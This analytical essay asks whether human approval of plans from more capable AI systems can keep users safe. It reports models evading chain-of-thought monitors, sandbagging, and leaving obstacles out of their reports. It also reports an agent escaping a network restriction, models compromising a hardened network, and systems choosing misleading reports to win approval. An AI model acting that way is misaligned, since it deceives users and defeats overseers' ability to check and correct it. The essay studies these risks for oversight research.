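If a system might depart from its plan, an obvious precaution is to look at its reasoning before it acts. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and developers run automatic monitors over it. A chain of thought is the closest thing in routine use to the easy inspection that Steinhardt and Amodei expected in 2013. It is useful only if it includes the considerations that affect what the model does.

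OpenAI acknowledged in the September overview that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

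Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors, so they show only that it can. OpenAI's other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks restrictions less often than Sol. But if a monitor relies partly on the chain of thought, fewer flags could mean either that there were fewer violations or that they were harder to see. OpenAI's monitors also see the model's actions, so they would probably still catch many of the cruder violations. They are more likely to miss a case where the action looks ordinary and only the reason for it is objectionable.

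OpenAI's safety overview from November 2026, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next release, is better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Both GPT-6.2 models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. thezvi expects that chain-of-thought monitoring already has, or soon will have, little value where it matters most. But he grants that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

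His forecast goes further than the test results, but the omitted obstacles are already a practical problem. Suppose the bakery's electricity supplier rejects the application for a night tariff, and the system reapplies under a different business category and succeeds. It could then truthfully report "Tariff changed, saving 21 per cent", and the owner would have no reason to ask how it happened until the supplier noticed the changed category.

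Another limit on this precaution is that a warning in the model's reasoning helps only if a person or another program can act on it in time. In AISI's simulations, Astra wrote in its readable reasoning that a reply was probably automatic, but attacked anyway.

### Permissions enforced outside the model

Defenders of user-confirming AI can reply that a separate program should enforce the approval step, so that it doesn't depend on the model's obedience. That program holds the passwords, and the model has no direct access to anything it could damage. When the model submits a request, such as setting the cold room to 12 degrees, the program shows it to the owner and sends the command only if she approves. If compaction deletes the rule about asking, the model still can't act without her approval. With read-only access to Yue's mail, the agent could have suggested deletions but not made them.

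This is the strongest reply for supporters of P1, and the organisations with the worst experiences in 2026 have moved towards it. SecurityBrief UK reported that after the July incident AISI began to review its evaluations so that containment would not depend on a model choosing not to test its limits. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An outside lock also makes refusal effective, because a refused command doesn't run, though the model can still ask again in different words.

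The lock can check only what it can recognise, though. It can compare a temperature with the approved one, but it cannot detect whether an email the owner has allowed the system to send to the supplier commits her to a three-year contract. If the model writes the description she sees, the lock guarantees only that she approved the description, which may be inaccurate. A careful designer would generate the description from the command itself, so that the screen shows the exact recipient and the full text of the message. But that gives her more to read, and she still has to work out the consequences.

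Open-ended plans are even harder to enforce. A program can check a command against "Set the cold room to 12 degrees from one until five", but not against "find a fair rota". The designer can require approval for every concrete change to the rota, which means the user has to answer many small questions, or allow a range of changes in advance, which lets the model make some of the decisions. Limits on the system's domain and resources can narrow that range. None of these checks stop the system from misleading the user in its recommendations, because it has to be able to report to the user.

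The control that keeps a system to the approved plan also has to withstand that system. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training at OpenAI got through a gap in a network restriction and reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours. An alarm that needs a human response is much weaker than a control that blocks the action.

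In December AISI described a harder test, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted route in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra each took control of the network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The conditions favoured the models, because AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI also gave the models the goal of breaking in, so the test measures their ability to do it and doesn't show whether they would try it while sorting someone's email.

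A network of many machines is also much harder to secure than a mail account with read-only access or an oven with no remote control. Simple controls like these can still work when the system plans far better than its user. A bakery's system could be far better than the owner at cutting costs and still be unable to move a dial that no computer can reach. The strength of a control depends on how the system's skill at breaking into computers compares with the skill of whoever built and maintains the control. In AISI's December test of that skill, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

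## Judging a plan one could not have made

If the controls hold and the system does exactly what the bakery owner approves, her safety depends on her own judgment and on any limits that contain her mistakes. P2, the premise that the user can recognise a disastrous plan, is easiest to defend when the plan was not selected for its power to mislead her. Suppose the system looks for the best way to cut her bill and reports honestly, and she reads the report carefully. She may still approve a disastrous plan, because the system is a better planner than she is.

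### What informed approval requires

Approval is informed when the user understands the plan's important consequences and would have refused a harmful plan. The system has to predict those consequences, and even a very capable system can get them wrong. It then has to report them without burying them among hundreds of trivial ones. The owner has to connect each important consequence with what she cares about, though she does not have to know how the compressor works. She failed to make that connection when she read "12 degrees" and thought only about the price of electricity.

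Nobody can tell from a single approval whether it was informed. A user who approves everything also approves every good plan, so her record looks perfect until she gets a bad one. To test her judgment, someone has to show her plans with known faults and count how many she refuses. Most experiments on this question work roughly this way.

### When checking is easier than making

A user might ask a system for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. Searching by hand and trying the prime numbers in order (2, 3, 5 and so on), the user would fail 22 times before reaching 83. If the system answers "83 and 97", the user can confirm this with one multiplication. The gap in effort between finding an answer and checking it grows quickly as the numbers get larger. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (Cook, 2024) describes the same problem with two primes of a thousand digits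 each. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible, and the security of the internet depends on that.

A user can check an answer like this equally well whether the system is slightly better than the user at factoring or a billion times better.

Christiano thinks real work resembles factoring more than critics admit. Yudkowsky had claimed that people could not check any AI plan powerful enough to save the world. Christiano called this probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain." Asked for examples, he said that a mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to produce one, and that it is easier to verify that a graphics chip is good than to build it.

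He attached conditions to some of his examples. A chip is clearly easy to check if you can run experiments on it, and software is easy to check if you can use it, get a clear explanation of it and have its author write good tests. He had less first-hand experience of judging a chip from its design. A user-confirming AI asks for approval before anything has happened, so the owner can't yet test the result. If the plan allows a small trial, the owner can run that first, for instance by warming the cold room for one afternoon with a single tray of custard in it. A plan whose harm is large and irreversible from the first step doesn't allow a trial.

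### Plans that nobody can check by reading

In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky imagined that the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn and you ask why. An honest and complete answer would be a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position the program has scored, and no human could read it. You could read a summary such as "otherwise you lose a rook", but you would have to trust that it left out nothing important.

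His other example was a DNA sequence that, according to the system, will produce a protein that cures cancer. People cannot confirm by thinking about the sequence that the protein will fold into the predicted shape, but they can make the protein in a laboratory and measure its shape. Doctors already prescribe some drugs without anyone fully understanding why they work, because trials have shown what the drugs do. The protein example is therefore a good argument against approving a plan after only reading it, but a weaker argument against approving it after tests.

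Yudkowsky's later essay *AGI Ruin* (last updated in May 2025) generalizes the argument. A powerful system considers options people never think of and acts in a world they only partly understand. If its plan achieves something people can't yet do, the plan probably relies on a fact they don't know, so they can't work out all its results from what they do know. He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. She could study every part and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws she has never heard of.

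This shows that a user cannot foresee every consequence, but P2 requires less than that. Although the medieval visitor can't explain why the air is cold, she would know after an hour in the room that the machine hadn't killed anybody.

Real cooling machines have a less reassuring history. Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants to avoid the known dangers of the older ones, which were poisonous or flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons would damage the ozone layer. The inventors were not superhuman and had not designed the refrigerant to deceive buyers, yet a buyer could have sat in a cooled room for a year without discovering this harm.

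John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argued that people who think checking is easy are looking at a selected sample of problems. They often have in mind the problems that computer scientists call NP, such as solving certain equations or guessing a password. But NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it is unsurprising that checking is easier than solving within that class.

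He offered a problem where the reverse is true. Writing a program that eventually stops takes a few seconds, since one that prints "hello" and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Christiano replied with an analogy about a pile of sand. If you ask for a pile more than six inches tall and someone brings one of 6.000001 inches, you need precise instruments to check it, but you can also just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, a user who receives a program she can't follow can ask for one that obviously stops. She doesn't have to sort every possible plan into safe and unsafe, as long as the system can find a useful plan that she can recognise as safe.

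They also disagreed about how reliable a check has to be. Wentworth said that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if a missed error carried a death sentence. Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers then either, and that delegation needs only a "meaningful probability" of detecting fraud. That is enough to deter fraud among people, since someone who expects to be exposed one time in three will usually not try it. But no threat can deter an honest mistake, so if the mistake would cause a disaster, the user has to catch it nearly every time.

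Wentworth's most useful point for the bakery is that expertise consists largely of knowing which questions to ask. The owner can easily check whether her electricity bill fell, but she needs some food science to realise that she should ask about bacteria. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later wrote that his best guess was that he and Christiano expect such different things from AI because they disagree about checking. He gave ergonomics as a typical property that buyers can't easily verify. You can test in the shop whether a chair holds your weight, but not what it will do to your back over ten years.

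### What a test covers

Both men have real examples, but the examples differ in what a test can show. A plan is easy to approve if a quick test can show whether it succeeds and would also reveal any serious side effect. Factoring meets both conditions because multiplying the proposed factors shows whether they are correct, and the factors have no other effect on the world.

People can often check a mathematical proof they could not have written, though they sometimes miss errors. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians generally accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Today an author can write a proof in a formal language, and a small program called a kernel can check every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement being proved means what the author intended, but this usually takes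 far less time than following the proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reviewed the evidence on ten advances that OpenAI had published. It found no confirmed, substantive error remaining in the principal results, but it did not rule out unresolved gaps or claim that people had independently reconstructed every informal proof.

| Plan | Short test of success | What the test can miss |
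|---|---|---|
| Two factors of a large number | Multiply them | Nothing |
| A formal proof | Run the kernel | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Warm afternoons in the cold room | Read the next bill | Spoiled custard |
| A new medicine | Compare patients in a trial | Harm that is rare or takes years |
| A ten-year strategy for a chain of bakeries | None | Nearly everything |

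The owner's request usually gives her a test of success, in this case a lower bill, but she can test for a side effect only if somebody has thought of it. She could write a list of conditions, such as no shift before four and no food above 5 degrees, and have a program check every plan against it. The list would grow with experience and protect her from every harm on it, however clever the planner, but not from a harm that nobody had listed, as with the refrigerant.

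*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), an essay about university mathematics, argues that the tasks for which AI is most useful, such as unfamiliar problems and research-level argument, have no limited check, so verifying an answer takes the full competence you hoped to do without. This claim is too sweeping, since the kernel provides a limited check for some research-level arguments, but it fits the bottom row of the table well. To judge a ten-year strategy, the owner would need to know about rents, wages and what her competitors will do, which is most of what she would need to write one.

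### Asking for a plan she can follow

A user can respond by refusing any plan she does not understand. This would exclude the unreadable tree of chess moves, and it gives the system a reason to look for simpler plans, as Christiano's customer does by asking for a taller pile.

The cost is the value of the plans she refuses. In the notation of Karnofsky's program, let a* be the best plan the search can find and b* the best plan that the user can follow. She gives up

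U(f(a*, D)) − U(f(b*, D))

each time she insists on b*. Suppose the system could save 30 per cent by adjusting the cold room every few minutes according to the weather, the price of power and forty sensor readings. She can't follow that, so she takes a fixed timetable that saves 18 per cent. The difference of 12 points is what the rule costs her. It probably grows as the system improves, because its best plans will depend more and more on things she doesn't know.

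In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky goes further, writing that if you can fully understand an AI's actions in some domain in advance, including all their effects, the AI is much weaker than humans in that domain. This is too strong for the kind of understanding a user normally needs. If the chess amateur plays only those engine moves whose point she can see within five moves, she will still play better than she would alone, because she can follow many combinations that she would never have found, but she will play much worse than the engine. Similarly, a user who insists on understandable plans gets only some of the benefit of a smarter system.

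A user can also understand every step of a plan without understanding its consequences. The step "Let the cold room warm up to 12 degrees" is easy to understand, but a user may not know what the warming would do. Explanations can even make a user less careful. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people check answers that an AI had taken from documents. Some participants had only the source document, some also saw relevant passages from it, and some saw an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, but people who read the explanations relied more on the AI's answers and became worse at spotting the wrong ones. For complex checks, the whole document may have been the better aid.

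If the system scores plans partly by how well the user will understand them, it has to predict her reactions. Its search may then favour whatever makes her feel that she understands, even if she doesn't.

### How well people find errors in AI work

Researchers can measure missed errors only where someone knows the right answer. Most experiments therefore involve a smaller capability gap than the one that worries Yudkowsky, but the results are still not encouraging.

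In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six small programming tasks with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

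Even advanced programmers fixed only 57 per cent of the silent defects, compared with 39 per cent for intermediate programmers and 17 per cent for beginners, though only seven people were in the advanced group. The participants could presumably have written the functions themselves, so the experiment shows how often people miss errors even when the planning gap is narrow. Haste probably caused some of the misses, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

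A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants found half of the silent defects (12 of 24) when the task immediately followed one in which the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they found 1 of 11. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, but the result is a reason to doubt that early failures will keep users alert.

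Experts did not do much better in a harder setting. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims in long research reports written by AI. Each specialist chose the research questions from a field in which they had published, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. These tests were claims with known answers, most containing a deliberate error, that the researchers had mixed in with the other claims. The specialists judged 60.8 per cent of them correctly.

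That figure is worse than it looks, because 120 of the 143 test claims contained a planted error, so someone who rejected every claim without reading it would have scored 84 per cent. We can calculate from the totals that the specialists caught between 53 and 73 per cent of the planted errors. They probably missed the others because checking a single claim can take hours and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

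The specialists did much better with help from AI agents. In three further rounds, the agents disputed some of the earlier verdicts and gave their evidence, and the specialists decided who was right. Their accuracy rose to 90.9 per cent. Some of the improvement may have come from having more time with the same reports, but the agents clearly found evidence that the specialists had missed. However, Huang and colleagues also report that during an audit, the specialist never ended up with the right answer when both the specialist and the agent had been wrong.

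*EduPanel* (2026) found a similar detection rate in another field. Experts reviewing an AI system's judgments of teaching videos caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct judgments. They changed their own ratings about as often after seeing a wrong judgment (21 per cent) as after a correct one (17 per cent).

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies in the setting closest to a user-confirming AI. They used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser, shows its plan for editing before it starts, and asks for approval before irreversible actions. In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company gave it everyday tasks. When they asked how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, 10 of 12 attempts ended in a wrong result. On a simpler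 task, ordering a pizza, one participant ended up with garlic puffs and fries in the order as well. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, though the browser showed only two.

For the last study, the researchers built a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Another 12 people judged finished answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 73 per cent of the time with the old display and 77 per cent with the new one, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. The averages in the paper imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their mean confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. When they caught an error, the new display helped them do so faster.

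Mathematicians provide some evidence on the other side. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses AI-written proofs for problems that arose in mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians refereed each proof. They found 24 errors in 13 of the 16 proofs that remained after the researchers excluded one especially unreliable system. Experts can therefore find many errors in attempts at problems that were too difficult for leading models. But the referees' reports also served as the answer key, so nobody knows how many errors all the referees missed.

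These experiments show that a checker's expertise and confidence are poor guarantees that errors will be caught, even when the gap between the system and the checker is narrow and the system isn't trying to get past the checker, apart from the errors that researchers planted. They do not show that people miss disasters as often as they miss a wrong aquarium price. A user will probably look harder at a plan that could kill someone, and a disaster may be more obvious than a faulty edge case.

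### Ten thousand approvals

A user who catches most disasters may still be unsafe if she approves enough plans. Let p be the chance that a plan would cause a disaster, r the share of disastrous plans that she refuses, and n the number of plans she considers. Then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))^n

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan in 1,000 contains a hidden disaster and the user catches 90 per cent of these disasters. On average, one disaster then gets through in every 10,000 plans, and the chance of at least one getting through over 10,000 plans is about 63 per cent. That chance falls to about 1 per cent if she catches 99.9 per cent of them, and rises to about 99 per cent if she catches only 57 per cent, as the advanced programmers did with silent defects.

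*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) describes an imagined AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day with 99 per cent accuracy. On average one paper a day is false, and the reader doesn't know which, so she cannot get the full value of the other 99 without checking them. The essay contrasts this AI with one that writes ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof.

The formula assumes independence, meaning that whether one plan is disastrous, and whether the user catches it, has no bearing on the next. But real mistakes cluster. Suppose nine owners in ten know enough food science to catch every hidden disaster and the tenth catches none. The average catch rate is still 90 per cent, but the chance that a randomly chosen owner suffers at least one disaster falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. The average number of disasters per owner stays at one, because the tenth owner can expect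 ten. She might learn from the first if her business survives it.

The formula also shows how a wider capability gap could make the user safer, since a better planner should make fewer mistakes. If p falls from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, a user who catches none of them is as safe as she was when she caught 90 per cent. Her approval then adds nothing to the safety the planner provides, and she can't measure p by watching a few hundred plans go well.

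p may not fall either. Better prediction helps a system avoid harms that lower a plan's score, but the bakery system's score doesn't account for custard. A stronger search will find larger savings, and some of them may come from making the cold room even warmer.

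## Plans chosen because the user will approve them

A user who overlooks some faults in ordinary plans is in more danger if the system shows her plans because she is likely to approve them, since her blind spots then affect which plans she sees. This can happen even if the system doesn't want to deceive her. A developer may notice that refused plans waste customers' time and add predicted approval to the score used to rank plans. The company may train its next version on a record of what customers accepted. Even without either change, a bakery owner who refuses nine plans and accepts the tenth has helped search for a plan she won't refuse.

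### How a search finds what she overlooks

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the system has 1,000 candidate plans for cutting the electricity bill, and 40 of them would make customers ill. The owner would see the danger in 36 of these and miss it in the other four. She would accept any harmless plan. If the system picks plans at random and tries again each time she refuses, she ends up with a harmful plan about once in 241 requests. Without her review, it would be once in 25, so her review removes about nine tenths of the danger.

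Now suppose the system ranks the plans by how much they save and shows them to her in order, starting with the one that saves the most. Many of the harmful plans will be near the top, because they save power by cutting corners on hygiene. In the worst case, all 40 harmful plans save more than any harmless one. She works down the list and refuses each plan whose danger she sees, so the first plan she accepts is certain to be one of the four whose danger she misses. Her chance of approving a harmful plan has risen from one in 241 to 100%, even though she judges plans as well as before.

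If the developer then adds predicted approval to the score, the system stops showing the user the 36 plans she would have refused. She sees one plan, likes it and approves it. The product seems to her to have improved, because it no longer suggests plans she objects to.

This only happens when the harm helps a plan rank higher. If she asks for a typeface for the menu, nothing would make any dangerous options rank above the safe ones, so a stronger search does her no harm.

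### The best-looking plan of a thousand

A simple model, which is also only an illustration, shows how much of a plan's apparent value is real. Let V be a plan's true value and E the error in the user's judgment of it. She sees only the sum

S = V + E

Assume that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her judgment is then unbiased, because her errors average zero across all plans.

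The system shows her the plan with the highest S out of 1,000. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. S has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the winning plan appears to be worth about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6. Because V and E vary equally, on average half of a high score comes from the plan's real value and half from overestimation, so the plan is really worth about 2.3.

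Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Here the user is disappointed but still better off than with a random plan, which would be worth 0 on average. If the system searches a million plans, the best-looking one appears to be worth about 6.9 and is really worth about 3.4. If it searches 1,000, the best-looking plan has only a one in 1,001 chance of being worse than the average plan. In this model, a supporter of approval can fairly say that choosing plans because the user will approve them gives the user better plans, though not as good as they look.

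The result depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Enormous errors are rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but much less rare than under a normal distribution, where they almost never occur. Suppose the errors are heavy-tailed, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x² for every x above 1. The winner of 1,000 plans then appears to be worth about 56 on average, but is really worth about 0.08. The winner of a million is really worth about 0.003. Searching through more plans makes the winner look better, but its true value falls towards that of a plan picked at random.

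A plan could score 10 by having a value of 5 and an error of 5, or a value of 0 and an error of 10. If value and error are both normally distributed, the first combination is about 72 billion times as likely, because two fairly unusual numbers are much more likely than one extremely unusual one. With the heavy-tailed errors, the second is more than 30,000 times as likely as the first, so the winning plan is nearly always an ordinary one that the user has badly misjudged.

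Which shape is more realistic probably depends on the request. If the owner is estimating a saving from her own past bills, she is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of fifty. But if a report convinces her that a poisonous recipe is safe, her error is as large as the harm, and nothing limits it. She can protect herself a little by distrusting plans that look too good, but this would reject most of the winning plans in the heavy-tailed model.

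Both versions also assume that her errors are unrelated to a plan's true value, so selection can at worst leave her with an average plan. This assumption fails in the cold room, where each extra degree increases both the saving and her error. Selection can then leave her with a plan much worse than average.

### Reports that act on their reader

The user's errors discussed so far existed before the system chose anything, but a system that writes its own reports can also cause errors. Yudkowsky's 2012 reply to Karnofsky includes an example from a reader's comment, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him he will certainly die soon, having predicted that he will kill himself after reading this. It counts this as a complete success, since the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing.

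The search treated the report as one more action with consequences, and the score did not include the patient's survival. Yudkowsky was answering people who would require only that the plan be understandable, and the report in the example is very easy to understand. Scoring only how good the outcome is doesn't help either, because the search can then choose a false report if it leads the user to do something that scores well.

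The example is extreme, but a developer could make the same mistake for quite sensible reasons. Karnofsky's program picks the plan with the highest value, U(f(a, D)), and only then describes it. Let q(a, r) be the chance that the user approves plan a after reading report r. A developer who wants fewer refusals might have the system choose the plan and the report together, so as to maximize

q(a, r) × U(f(a, D))

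Suppose one plan saves the bakery 30 per cent by warming the cold room. The owner has a 20 per cent chance of approving it if the report mentions bacteria and a 90 per cent chance if it doesn't. Another plan is harmless, saves 18 per cent, and has a 95 per cent chance of approval with an honest report. Multiplying each saving by its chance of approval gives scores of 6, 27 and 17.1, so the system proposes warming the cold room and leaves the bacteria out of the report. Karnofsky's version would also have picked that plan, but it would have had no reason to prefer the misleading report. If the report had been honest, the owner would probably have refused and been offered the harmless plan next.

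### The 2013 exchange on manipulation

Yudkowsky and Amodei argued about whether a designer can rule this out. In the transcript MIRI published, Yudkowsky gave two reasons for doubt. One was that "the absence of manipulation" is not a natural category, meaning a concept that a system forms anyway because prediction requires it. A system that gets a natural category wrong makes bad forecasts and can use those errors to correct itself. What people will agree to is a natural category, but it includes everything they can be fooled into agreeing to, because a system that ignored the effect of wording would predict their answers badly. Distinguishing between convincing the baker and manipulating her would not improve any forecast, so learning to predict would not lead the system to make that distinction.

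His other reason was that manipulation is a convergent instrumental goal, meaning a subgoal that helps with almost any final goal. A system for cutting bills and a system for designing cakes would both achieve more of their goals if the owner said yes more often.

Steinhardt disputed the first reason. He argued that a good predictor would do better to separate the causes of agreement, because rational deliberation and an emotional appeal work differently. What a person really wants would then be one concept among perhaps a thousand in the system's model, though he granted that the system might not treat it as special. This gives some reason for hope, because a designer could try to tie the system's goal to that concept, but someone would still have to find it first.

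Amodei proposed asking whether the person's response to the AI is part of the AI's plan, instead of whether the AI is manipulating the person. A system that considers how someone will react to its words seemed dangerous to him, and one that considers everything except that reaction seemed much less so. In the formula above, his test is whether q appears in what the system maximizes. This improves on a ban on manipulation because a programmer can check a written objective for q without settling what manipulation is.

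He also suggested allowing only a limited number of rounds of feedback before the developers change the design, and keeping as little information as possible from one round to the next. Yudkowsky replied that if, for example, you have the system design an aeroplane's wing, restart it, and have it design the rest of the plane to fit, whatever led it to manipulate you the first time will do so again. He also expected a capable system to reason about people routinely, because so many of its tasks would involve them. The bakery example supports this, since any plan that changes the bakers' shifts has to account for how people react.

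A plan can pass Amodei's test and still be disastrous. Yudkowsky imagined asking for computer code for a facility that makes proteins to cure malaria. The code also contains the beginnings of a small AI, which would cure malaria by another route. The system doesn't hide the small AI, but its explanation is hard to follow and the label reads "malaria curing efficiency modulator". The humans run the code anyway. Amodei was surprised that nobody would catch this, because the predicted future with the small AI would soon look very different from the one without it, and a decent report would show both.

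Yudkowsky accepted that people would catch any errors they could recognise in such forecasts, unless someone had stopped the system from looking more than a year ahead, believing this made it safer. Steinhardt found the objection strange, but it is a fair warning. People add safeguards at different times for different reasons, and a limit meant to prevent long-term scheming would also stop the system from making the forecast the user needs.

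They then considered a user who can judge a plan only by the system's own forecasts. Suppose the system predicts that nanomachines will consume the Earth within 20 years whichever plan she picks, and within 19 if she switches the system off. Amodei said he would switch it off anyway unless he had very high confidence in its honesty. Steinhardt added that without such confidence, even using the system to answer questions is dangerous.

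### A system that knows little about people

A more drastic way to stop the system from planning around the user's reaction is to deny it detailed knowledge of people. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that may model minds only in ways its makers have approved. A summary on Arbital explains the name by comparing the AI to the followers of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, from a time when scientists didn't think it respectable to discuss what goes on inside people's heads.

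Such a system could still be extremely good with material objects and technology. In the bakery, it could work out how heat moves through the cold room, how fast bacteria grow in custard and when to run the ovens. It could not predict whether two bakers would put up with a 2 a.m. shift, or what customers would do if the croissants cost more. It couldn't tailor an explanation to what the owner already knows, so its reports would probably be harder to read. The Arbital article calls the restriction very severe, partly because it would block obvious ways for the system to learn what its users want, even when they give it limited orders.

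It would also be difficult to build. The makers would need a reliable way to notice every time the system models a human being, including when it models something that humans partly affect, such as electricity prices, which rise when people come home and cook. Alternatively, human monitors could approve each new subject before the system thinks about it, but according to the article, the system might come up with a new one every second.

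A commenter on the article doubted that anyone would accept such a loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also thought that a system which becomes dangerous as soon as it thinks about people must have a deeper fault that would cause trouble anyway. That seems right for a system with hostile aims, but it is less convincing for the formula with q in it, where the harm comes from the ability to predict the user's reaction. Keeping the system ignorant of people would not help with the 40 harmful plans, however, because the system ranked them by their savings and needed no model of the owner.

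### Training on human judgments

A system can also acquire persuasive habits without predicting how anyone will react, because developers commonly train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers. Developers train a second program, called a reward model, to imitate those judgments, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

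Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested how training models for human approval affects the people who check their output (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Human judges had three minutes to check each answer and ten to check each program. After training, judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the setting, but hardly any more of it was correct. The share of wrong answers that judges accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent with one reward model and from 47 to 70 per cent with the other. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 30 to 48 per cent.

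The judges still used all their time on the stories, and they spent slightly longer than before on the programs. But the trained model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues had rewarded the model for code that passed the two simplest tests of each problem, as a stand-in for what a hurried person would check. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and sometimes passed every test that a judge wrote. In one example, such a program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt passed 58 per cent, but it was more readable and the judge saw at once that it was wrong.

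This is weaker evidence that ordinary training teaches models to mislead than it first seemed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that the study's code cut the stories so short during training that the model could not have known the right answer in about 87 per cent of cases. The reward model was not given the stories at all, so it could reward only arguments that sounded plausible. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these problems in one of the three settings and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent.

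The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges, and they did little with the programming task, though the code had truncated roughly a third of its problems. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team pointed out that such truncation is common in widely used training software, and said they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people with no time to check a long document.

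The 2024 study is now weak evidence about what normal training does, but it is still informative about approval from someone who can't see the facts, which is the position of a user with a wide checking gap. The model earned more reward by being right when the reward could depend on the truth, but otherwise it could earn reward only by being plausible. Unlike the 2024 model, a superhuman planner would know the right answer even if its user did not, and it might give that answer when doing so would not reduce its reward. Chandna and colleagues also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has happened in real products that learned from their users' reactions rather than those of paid judges. A system trained on which plans its customers approved would also be learning from users' reactions.

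### How well AI systems persuade

Whether misleading reports would work depends on the influence gap, and researchers have measured part of it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that was trying to win them over, and rated the proposal again. The effects are relative to a non-political chat.

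| Persuader | Average shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of an online panel | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research each, and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who opposed the proposal at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to the AI ended up in favour, against 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI average. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

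Such results depend on the measure and the model. In *This House Debates AI*, an older model won only 51.2 per cent of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. But the raters judged who debated better, and did not report whether they had changed their own minds.

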